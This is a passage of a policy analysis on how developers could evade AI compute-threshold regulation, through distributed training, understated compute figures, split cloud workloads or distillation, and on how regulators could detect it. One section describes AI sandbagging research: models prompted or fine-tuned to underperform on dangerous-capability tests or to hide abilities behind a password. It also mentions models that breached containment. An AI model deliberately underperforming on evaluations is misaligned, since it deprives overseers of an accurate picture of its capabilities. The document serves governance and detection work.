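The developer might instead license the model to a company outside the EU, which builds a product on it to sell in Europe. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is, and treats the developer as the model's provider. The developer avoids being the provider only if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. In that case, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider.

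The exclusion therefore moves the duties to another company. A firm that put the 1.5T model into a customer-service tool would have to notify the Commission about a model it had not trained and assess the model's systemic risks, perhaps without access to the weights. Most firms would presumably choose another supplier, so the developer would lose both direct and indirect European sales. The Commission does not explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. A licence term would be weak evidence if the developer kept supplying firms it knew were selling in Europe.

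*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that the revoked American executive order and California's SB 53 both apply to developers that train models above the threshold, and that SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers. Such rules can cover a model that nobody sells, but to enforce them the government needs something within its reach, such as the developer's office, assets or customers. California has this with the large laboratories based there. A foreign developer with no American business could probably ignore a state penalty, whereas the EU can order a provider to withdraw its model from the market.

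### Four versions of the 1.5T run

A developer that trains abroad and sells in the EU has the same duties as one that trains in the EU. The model was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. Only the timing of the notice is uncertain. The Commission expects it before the large pre-training run, but a developer that decided to enter the EU a year after training was not planning to be a provider when the run began. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but the natural reading is that the developer must notify the Commission once it decides to enter the market.

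The European and American approaches differ most for a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. In the EU, coverage depends on the limits of the exception for internal use. The Act would cover an American bank that used its model to screen loan applications from customers in France, because the process affects their rights. If the bank used the model only to draft memos for its staff in Ohio, it would have placed nothing on the EU market, however much compute it had used. The executive order would have covered the model either way, because it required companies to report the training itself. In California, a developer that released nothing would not have to publish a transparency report, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

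Splitting a run between two countries, with 0.75T in each, does not reduce the total that either regulator counts, because the EU and California laws include operations performed abroad. Both halves also update the same weights, so the developer cannot claim to have two models, as it might with separate runs that it merges later. Splitting the run would help only under a law that counted domestic computing alone. It would make the total harder to check, however, because the records would be in two legal systems.

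A foreign affiliate could also train the model for a parent company that sells it in the EU. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name, so the parent is responsible for the full 1.5T. The group cannot easily use the one-third rule for independent modifiers either, because an affiliate that continues training the parent's model at the parent's request is not independent. An American rule that applies to whoever trains a model is easier to avoid this way, because the parent could say that it had trained nothing. Whether this argument succeeded would depend on how the law defined a developer and on who had planned and paid for the run.

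### Why a run no longer needs one site

Developers have usually trained large models in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes different data and calculates a correction to the weights. The groups average their corrections after every step to keep the copies identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

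In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that trains separate copies of a model for many steps, then averages their accumulated changes. Exchanging changes as rarely as every 500 steps cut traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance. Later methods also compress the changes before sending them.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines distributed training as one organisation coordinating sites that are far apart, usually because it cannot get enough electricity in one place. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator. OpenAI and Google have already trained frontier models (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, respectively) across several data centres, although neither company has published the distances between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training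 solve AI's power problem?*, however, predicts that developers will build sites of several gigawatts before they spread a run over thousands of kilometres.

Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. The table gives their compute, calculated with the 6 · P · D formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
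| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised training run by compute when its developers reported it in March 2026, but it used less than 5% of the EU threshold. Anyone with suitable chips could join or leave during the run. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge (67.1 against 65.6), and lower on HellaSwag, which tests common sense (80.6 against 84.3). They acknowledge that the models differed in data and training recipe. The result shows that the method works at this scale, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison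 is little evidence of how the method would fare at the current frontier.

Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developer stopped training after about two days because of the cost. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the run as a test of the system and reports that it reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

Google DeepMind has tested training across a few large sites with modest links between them. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In his benchmark comparison, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports that pre-training with this method did not make post-training less effective.

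### What distance does to the count

Distributed training loses efficiency for much the same reason as model merging, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a factor of 6.

Splitting a run across sites makes a threshold on total compute harder to avoid for a developer that reports honestly. To match a central run of 1.5T, a developer with eight copies would need about 2.25T, all of which would count. If it stopped at 0.95T to stay under the threshold, its model would be about as good as one from a central run of 0.63T. Splitting a run can therefore help only with evasion, by making an undeclared run harder to find.

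### Rules that depend on seeing the hardware

Some rules apply to computing clusters themselves, and developers could avoid them by splitting training across sites. The 2023 executive order covered clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule raised the connection threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Two sites linked at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, would apparently have counted as two clusters under either definition.

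However, the cluster threshold was so high that a developer hardly needed to split training across clusters. A single cluster just below the threshold, running at half its peak speed, could complete 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 35 days. This mattered less while developers also had to report the training run, whatever hardware they used.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a much stricter rule as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the agreement's definition of a cluster already includes chips networked to work together, so an unregistered distributed run would be illegal. This would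 be hard to prove, because the owner of one small set of chips could deny that it was part of anything larger.

### The 2026 MIRI paper

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether a determined developer could exploit this weakness. He assumed that every site stayed below the 16-chip limit and had only an ordinary internet connection, and that the developer could train for up to two years. In the simulation, the hardware for an undeclared run cost about $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26. Rahman concludes that developers can use distributed training to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold, and that this enforcement gap is growing.

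The $31 million figure needs care when applied to the EU, because the AI Act has no cluster registration rule. A developer willing to conceal a run from the Commission could use an ordinary data centre and not declare it. Paying extra to scatter the hardware would make sense only if a rule like MIRI's were also in force.

The simulated models are also weaker than their compute suggests. Small sites limit model size, so the developer has to train a small model for much longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10^25 FLOP run produces a model equal to a well-proportioned one trained centrally with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10^26 run, which would cost $3.8 billion, produces a model equal to one trained with 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the compute. He considers this adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, which are cheaper to run.

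He calibrated the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. He considers it a robust finding that such runs can cross the thresholds, but the exact values above 10^26 very uncertain. The two-year limit also assumes that a treaty has slowed progress. At current rates of progress, he estimates that the longest sensible run is about four and a half months, since a run started later with better methods and hardware would overtake a longer one. He says that a six-month run would still cross the thresholds.

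The table shows how Rahman rates the possible countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
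| Memory threshold for clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Chip tracking works well against distributed training because distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips. A registry would record who owns each chip, and future chips could confirm their approximate location by how quickly they respond to a signal from a known server. Most chips already in use lack this function, and an evader could combine older, unregistered chips with newer ones.

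Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would close a gap in MIRI's own proposal. A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone allows larger models than its drafters intended. Rahman estimates that with the memory threshold, training a model of the same quality would take about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's earlier summary had estimated that the cost would nearly double.

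More sites mean more staff, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman's model for rewarding informants is the US securities regulator's programme, which pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The argument about staff is strongest for the largest runs. MIRI's summary refers to tens of thousands of sites, but the simulated run at 10^25 FLOP needs only dozens before the memory limit applies, and a small, loyal team might manage that many. At that scale, the regulator would depend more on the registry and on records of chip purchases.

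### Ball, Transformer and what has happened since

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, late 2024) that training across several data centres would undermine thresholds. His main example was a proposed rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. A customer could split the run between facilities and stay below the limit at each. He did not worry much about the leading American companies doing this, and thought the danger came from other actors.

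His example shows the weakness of a limit that applies to each facility. The EU and Californian thresholds apply to a run's total compute, so they would still cover a declared run that was divided between facilities. He was unsure whether developers could divide a run between facilities with different owners or between different types of chip. Covenant-72B has since shown that contributors without a common owner can train a model together, and Google DeepMind has mixed two generations of its own chips in one run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that work on the customer checks he criticised was not keeping pace with the risk.

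Transformer reached the opposite conclusion in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, after speaking to Lennart Heim, co-author of the case for compute as a first filter, and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train frontier models, even across several sites, so a government could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could compare records to find a training run split between providers. Transformer added that secret sites would need large fibre-optic construction projects that would be easy to notice.

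The argument from ownership has held up better than the one from construction. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment used connection speeds that existing links between data centres can provide, and Covenant-72B was trained over the ordinary internet. Neither experiment reduced the number of chips that a frontier model needs. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. The compute used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI did not expect these networks to gather that much compute this decade.

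Transformer cautioned that reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training and is easier to spread across sites. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has since used more than 800 machines to generate training attempts for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the distributed method was the cause.

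Ansari is less reassured than Transformer, and warns that frontier training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

A community network could cross the EU threshold well before it reached the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Much of that hardware would be poorly suited to AI training, however. If volunteers trained a model above the threshold and offered it in the EU, the project's coordinator would usually have to notify the Commission. Some developers want networks with no coordinator, though none had fully achieved this by July 2025. The guidelines do not specify who would be responsible for a model trained by such a network.

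## Checking a declared compute figure

The compute rules now in force all start from a count made by the party responsible for the model. A regulator that doubts the count could test it against a second estimate made by another method, the model's performance, a cloud company's records, or an account from someone who worked on the training run.

Suppose the developer in the running example carries out its 1.5T run but declares 0.9T. It has understated its total by a factor of about 1.7, far outside the 30% margin, and has not sent the required notification.

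### Comparing two estimates

Erben and colleagues would require providers to estimate compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's size and training data. They would apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product). The European Commission accepts a single estimate by any suitable method. But the technical documentation that the Act requires also covers training time, design specifications and known or estimated energy consumption, so the AI Office could request that documentation and make a second estimate itself.

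Even honest estimates differ. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An earlier comparison that they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as implausible, and so as evidence of non-compliance.

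With a tenfold cutoff, a declared 0.9T would look suspicious only if the other estimate exceeded 9T. A twofold cutoff would still miss any true total up to 1.8T. A gap like that between 0.9T and 1.5T is unremarkable even when the figures are honest. The check works worst for the developers with the most reason to understate, whose true totals are between about T and 2T, because they need to hide less than half of their compute.

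Using the geometric mean helps a little. If the developer leaves the hardware estimate at 1.5T and falsifies only the other one, the false figure must be below 0.67T to bring the mean under T. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of at least 2.25, slightly more than honest estimates usually do. The mean can also exempt an honest provider whose hardware estimate is over the threshold. For example, estimates of 1.18T and 0.84T, which differ by a factor of 1.4, have a mean just under T.

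A more serious problem is that the same company supplies the figures for both estimates. According to Erben and colleagues, chips training a language model typically reach 20% to 60% of their peak speed. The 1.5T run uses about 3,900 H100s for 90 days at 50%. If the developer reported 30%, the hardware estimate would fall to 0.9T, even though the chip count, dates and invoices were accurate. If it also reported 15 trillion training tokens instead of 25 trillion, the other estimate would also fall to 0.9T.

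Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the provider supplies both the information being checked and the information used to check it. To check the figure directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

A false figure is still harder to maintain if the regulator asks for more records, such as the small test runs engineers used to predict utilisation, statistics on the training data, and energy use. Energy use is probably a weak check on the 30% utilisation figure, since it mainly confirms how many chips ran and for how long, which the developer reported truthfully. Utilisation logs are better evidence, but in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and complete logs would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues would therefore let providers submit averages for the whole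 run, though these are easier to falsify.

### Performance that looks too good

A regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from its capabilities. Scaling laws relate pre-training compute to loss, and loss helps to predict benchmark scores, so high scores suggest a large training run. The method needs no confidential information, and a regulator could use it for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The regulator would have to combine results from many tests, because compute is a poor predictor of performance on a single task.

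In the running example, the model performs like one trained with 1.5T but has a declared total of 0.9T. Ordinary progress in training efficiency can produce the same mismatch. If efficiency triples each year, a model honestly declared at 0.9T will match a 1.5T model that used methods five or six months older. If it grows sixfold, the difference is three or four months. A regulator that compared new models with last year's would suspect most of the good new ones. It could correct for progress, but estimates of the annual gain range from 3 to 60 times.

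Distillation can produce a larger mismatch than the false declaration. At the 60% saving of the best distilled models, an honestly declared 0.6T student could look like a 1.5T model. Small amounts of synthetic data can have a similar effect on particular tests. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after further training with about 2% of its original compute. Inferring the model's compute from that score would badly overestimate it.

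The method can also miss a false declaration. A developer can train or prompt a model to score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and the version a regulator tests may differ from the one customers use. The comparison needs reliable compute figures for other models, and few developers publish them.

If a model scores unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator has reason to ask the developer why. The answer can be useful even if the declared figure is correct. For example, the developer might truthfully explain that it distilled the model from a teacher model, which the regulator could not have learned from the student's compute figure.

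### What cloud companies' records show

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing and maintenance. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that non-confidential information, most of which these companies already have, can reveal the type of a workload and the amount of compute it uses. This evidence comes from someone other than the developer, unless the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

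Billing records set only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used the same chips for other work. In the running example, they would show 8.4 million H100 chip-hours, which is enough for 3T at peak speed. The developer could reply that it trained the model with 0.9T and used the remaining chip-hours for failed experiments, which the European Commission does not count. The records would be more conclusive if a customer rented only enough chips for 0.5T, since it could not have trained a 1.5T model on them.

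About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need to enforce EU law abroad or cooperate with other governments to get the records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which providers ask their cloud company for data to prove they have complied. In the United States, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule on verifying cloud customers' identities and the use of cloud services to train large models, but had not finalised it by March 2025.

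### Detecting split workloads

A developer could also divide a run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that each sees only a part. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three forms of compute structuring:

- sequential workloads, where each job continues from the weights that the previous one produced;
- disaggregated workloads, where jobs run at the same time and periodically exchange updates;
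- masking, where a customer makes training look like something else, such as serving users or simulating the weather.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They also assume that each company records the hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use of every job without seeing the customer's code or data, verifies its customers' identities, and reports large jobs to the other companies or to a regulator. Only part of this reporting exists today, and they expect the main obstacle to be political, because several jurisdictions would have to cooperate.

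Each cloud company first compares a job with limits on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of connections between machines. A job counts as training if it reaches all three limits or the customer declares it as training. An undeclared job that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that the system detects the parts of a divided run.

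The system then adds up each customer's suspect jobs over every time interval. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. If the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches its limit, the system refers the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through the scenarios and report no experiments. Splitting a run into consecutive jobs does not help the customer, because the system adds up their compute. Parallel jobs have to exchange updates, and for a frontier model this traffic would be large and regular even after a 500-fold reduction. Masking can add fake activity but cannot reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs.

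According to the masking argument, a large training job cannot look small, but it might still look like another kind of large job. The method therefore treats every large job as suspect, which causes many false alarms. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model within it would take at least three or four years. For a model at the EU threshold, that limit is roughly the peak speed of 80 to 110 H100s. They accept unnecessary inspections partly because so few companies can finance frontier training. But 100 H100s cost about $1.8 million a year at $2 per chip per hour, and many companies that can afford this never train a large model.

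The method fails if developers can train the parts of a model with hardly any data passing between them, especially if each part is small. Seferis and Fist give the example of training experts separately and then combining them, and note that nobody has shown this to work at frontier scale. That is still true, although *FlexOlmo* has since combined separately trained experts into useful models at a much smaller scale. As Ansari points out, cloud records also miss developers that own their data centres, and some of the largest developers do.

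### Recognising and measuring training

Ansari reports a finding from a game-theoretic analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, that checks on cloud customers depend on specialised metrics that reveal a user's identity and intent, rather than on compute thresholds. A cloud company may therefore be unable to recognise training from an operations threshold alone, since it shows only that a job is large. RAND suggests, for example, measuring the share of a job's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the paired multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's work. Seferis and Fist's three limits all measure size or speed, so their method relies on inspectors to find out what a large job was for.

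Software can learn to recognise training from signals such as power consumption and memory use. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that such classifiers had reached 95% accuracy with cooperative customers, but that nobody had systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since reported 98.2% accuracy overall and 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

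A regulator could also meter the power of a whole data centre, without relying on its operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data. Their method for telling training apart from serving users detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. At those rates, the developer in the running example would need 2.9T to 5.5T to match the result of a 1.5T run. Ansari warns that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

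These methods are most useful against undeclared runs. When a developer declares 0.9T, the regulator already knows about the run and needs to check how much compute it used. A meter on each chip would measure that directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they are meant for debugging. Purpose-built mechanisms would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Even a perfect meter would count the experiments and evaluations that the Commission excludes, so the developer would still have to say which operations belonged to which activity.

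### Information requests and whistleblowers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to supply its documentation and other information. To check a compute figure, it could ask for chip reservations, utilisation logs and the inputs to each estimate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider for an incorrect or misleading answer. When the Commission asks, a provider with a false figure in its files must either correct it or repeat it and risk a fine.

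The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model through an API or its source code if the documents are not enough. An evaluation can show a model's abilities, but not how many operations its training took. The most direct way to check a compute figure would be to enter a data centre and examine its records, but the same chapter gives the Commission no express right to do so.

Employees may know things that are missing from the documents. Engineers know how well the chips ran, finance staff know what the company paid for, and the cloud company's staff know what the company rented. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to reports of infringements. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees of both model providers and cloud companies, and leave the regulator to decide whether the directive is sufficient. An EU directive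 may offer little practical protection to an engineer employed in California or China.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General. An accountant who tracks chip-hours may fall outside that group and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not require developers to file a compute figure. A developer that wrongly treats its model as below the threshold publishes nothing, so the state may have no false statement to check unless it starts an investigation.

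### False records and true low counts

The table lists the routes that leave something false or missing in the developer's records.

| Route | What is false or missing | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring 0.9T for a 1.5T run | utilisation or token count | logs, data records, employees |
| Leaving out private synthetic data or reinforcement learning | part of the total | billing records, data records, employees |
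| Not declaring a run at all | the notification | cloud records, power metering, employees |
| Splitting a run among cloud accounts and declaring one part | the other parts | combined cloud records |
| Using a supposedly independent company to continue the training | the claim of independence | contracts, correspondence, employees |

A developer can keep accurate records while stopping at 0.95T, publishing its synthetic data, distilling a larger teacher or putting a router in front of three separate models. An independent company that adds just under a third of the original compute can also keep accurate records, as can a developer that found a better algorithm. In these cases, checking would only confirm that the declared figure was correct.

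Sometimes the records are accurate but the parties disagree about how to interpret them. For example, a developer might generate ten batches of data and train only on the best. An inspector could confirm this from the logs, but the Commission would still have to decide whether the compute used to generate the other nine counts toward the training total.

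## Triggers that do not rest on compute alone

A regulator needs a legal ground other than the compute count to examine a model whose true total is below the threshold. It could designate the model individually, test what the model can do, go by the company's size, combine compute with cost, or apply a rule against avoidance itself. Each option would cover some of the routes described so far, but would also give developers something new to work around.

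### Designating a model below the threshold

The EU already allows decisions on individual models. Under Article 51, the European Commission may classify a model as one with systemic risk if it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presents these decisions as a complement to the threshold. The Commission has to make an overall assessment using Annex XIII of the Act, which lists:

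- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
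- the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives no weights, and compute is one criterion among seven, so a total below 10^25 FLOP is no defence.

The European Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)), which is 31 votes when the panel is full. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

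There is no sign that the Commission has designated a model yet. It appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In late November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, but mentioned no alert or designation. Some of the August requests could still help with models below the threshold, because they went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A provider would have to disclose an unreleased teacher model in that summary.

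A developer that stays below the threshold benefits even if the Commission knows all about its model, because the burden of proof shifts to the Commission. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, while below it the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That may be difficult for a model as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the largest runs are now much bigger. At the $2 rental price used earlier, the $500 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 corresponds to about 45 times the EU threshold. The Commission might have to rely on the model's reach instead.

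Designation works well for a distilled student or an unusually efficient small run, if the model is good enough or popular enough. It works less well for three separate 0.5T models behind a router, because the Commission designates models, and each of the three would have to qualify on its own. If an independent company adds 0.29T to a 0.9T base, the Commission would first have to establish that this company is a provider, even though its addition is below the one-third criterion.

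Developers could exploit the delay before designation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider designated under Annex XIII has duties only from when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas the duties apply retroactively to a provider that crossed the compute threshold without notifying the Commission. A developer that is truly below the threshold therefore loses little by waiting for a decision that may never come. It could also replace its models quickly. A student model trained from scratch is arguably a new model, so each one would need a new decision and could spend its first months on the market without the duties.

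A developer could also avoid meeting the reach criterion by selling through a few resellers, each of which counts as one business customer, or by publishing its model's weights, since people who download a model need not register with anyone. The Commission's research centre commissioned a study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

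Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has a trigger based purely on users. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act after the service reported more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). That count does not depend on how OpenAI trains its models. But a user threshold can apply only after launch, and one this high would miss a specialist hacking model with 200 customers.

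### Testing capability directly

Under the EU Act, high-impact capabilities are enough to give a model systemic risk, even without designation. The European Commission holds that the duties apply from the moment a model has those capabilities. So in principle, the Act already covers a 0.95T model that performs at the frontier.

Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks by delegated act, a provider has to notify the Commission only when it crosses the compute threshold or modifies a model with high-impact capabilities by more than the one-third criterion. The provider of an efficient frontier model below 10^25 FLOP would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but would not have to notify the Commission, which might never learn that these duties applied.

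A delegated act could close this gap by making a test result trigger notification. The collection of studies for the Commission that includes Erben and colleagues' work also contains *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, a study of safety benchmarks, and a framework that uses changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it counts as new. This framework would suit a model passed from one company to another, where the share of compute is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. The collection's editors caution that the field has no clear scientific consensus yet.

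A capability trigger applies however the developer obtained the capability, whether by merging weights, distillation or better algorithms. It can also cover a router if the regulator tests the whole system. But someone has to run the tests, and a company that modifies a model without becoming its provider has no duty to run them.

Testing comes late in a model's development, so Heim and Koessler would use it alongside compute to make sure of catching the most capable models. Developers can forecast benchmark scores before training, and the European Commission invites providers to do this when they contest a classification, but a developer that wants a low forecast can easily produce one.

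The standard also moves, because it depends on the most advanced models of the day. A developer could hold its model back until competitors have released better ones and it is no longer among the most advanced. A fixed level would prevent this, but it would cover more models every year as efficiency improved.

Deliberate underperformance is a more direct way around a test. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that prompts could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus score worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. They also fine-tuned models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. In a comparable case in 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test.

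A developer near the line would not need to hide much. Suppose the regulator sets the line at the ability of a model trained with T. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a run of 1.5T scores higher than a run of T by

0.168 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.07

while better methods raised the scale by about 0.3 a year. The developer would have to conceal the equivalent of less than three months of progress, which is probably within the range that ordinary choices about testing can produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, for instance, depended heavily on whether extended reasoning was on. A developer could test without tools, limit the length of the model's reasoning, or submit an early version, and describe each choice accurately.

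A rule could reduce this by requiring that models be judged on the best performance a competent tester can obtain with the tools and settings available to customers. It would also need testers who do not depend on the developer for their next contract. The AI Office has held a workshop on this and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but that work concerns models already classified as having systemic risk. Using the same evaluators to decide which models get that classification would give developers a much stronger reason to influence the result.

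### Regulating the company

Dean Ball argued in 2024 that distributed training would undermine compute thresholds. In 2025 he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggest that the law should apply to companies based on characteristics such as high spending on AI research and development. Compute thresholds were becoming a worse guide to capability as developers found other ways to improve models. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it uses unreleased models and protects its technical secrets. Financial regulators supervise banks as institutions for similar reasons, rather than examining only loans above a certain size.

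If the trigger were $1 billion of spending a year, a company above it could merge models, distil them or train them on three continents, and all the spending would still be on its books. The trigger would cover an unreleased teacher together with its student, and the company could not escape by making one model smaller. Of the five designs, only this one would make most of the routes in the earlier sections pointless for a large developer.

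The developer in the running example might not be large, however. Its 1.5T run costs about $17 million in the EU, so a $1 billion trigger would exempt it even if it did nothing to avoid regulation. At the American threshold the run costs about $170 million, and the company would reach $1 billion only if it spent nearly five times that amount on everything else. The trigger also would not cover the independent company that adds 0.29T to someone else's model for $3.3 million.

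Critics of entity-based rules can reply that the danger is in the model, which has the same abilities whoever owns it. A company can publish, sell or lose its weights, and the next holder may be tiny. Defenders can answer that the largest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, so regulators can see a danger before small companies can reproduce it. By the efficiency estimates given earlier, a capability that now takes 10T would take T after roughly 7 to 25 months. That warning is useful if somebody acts on it, but it does not make the small company's model any safer. An entity-based rule can be combined with a model-based one to cover these cases.

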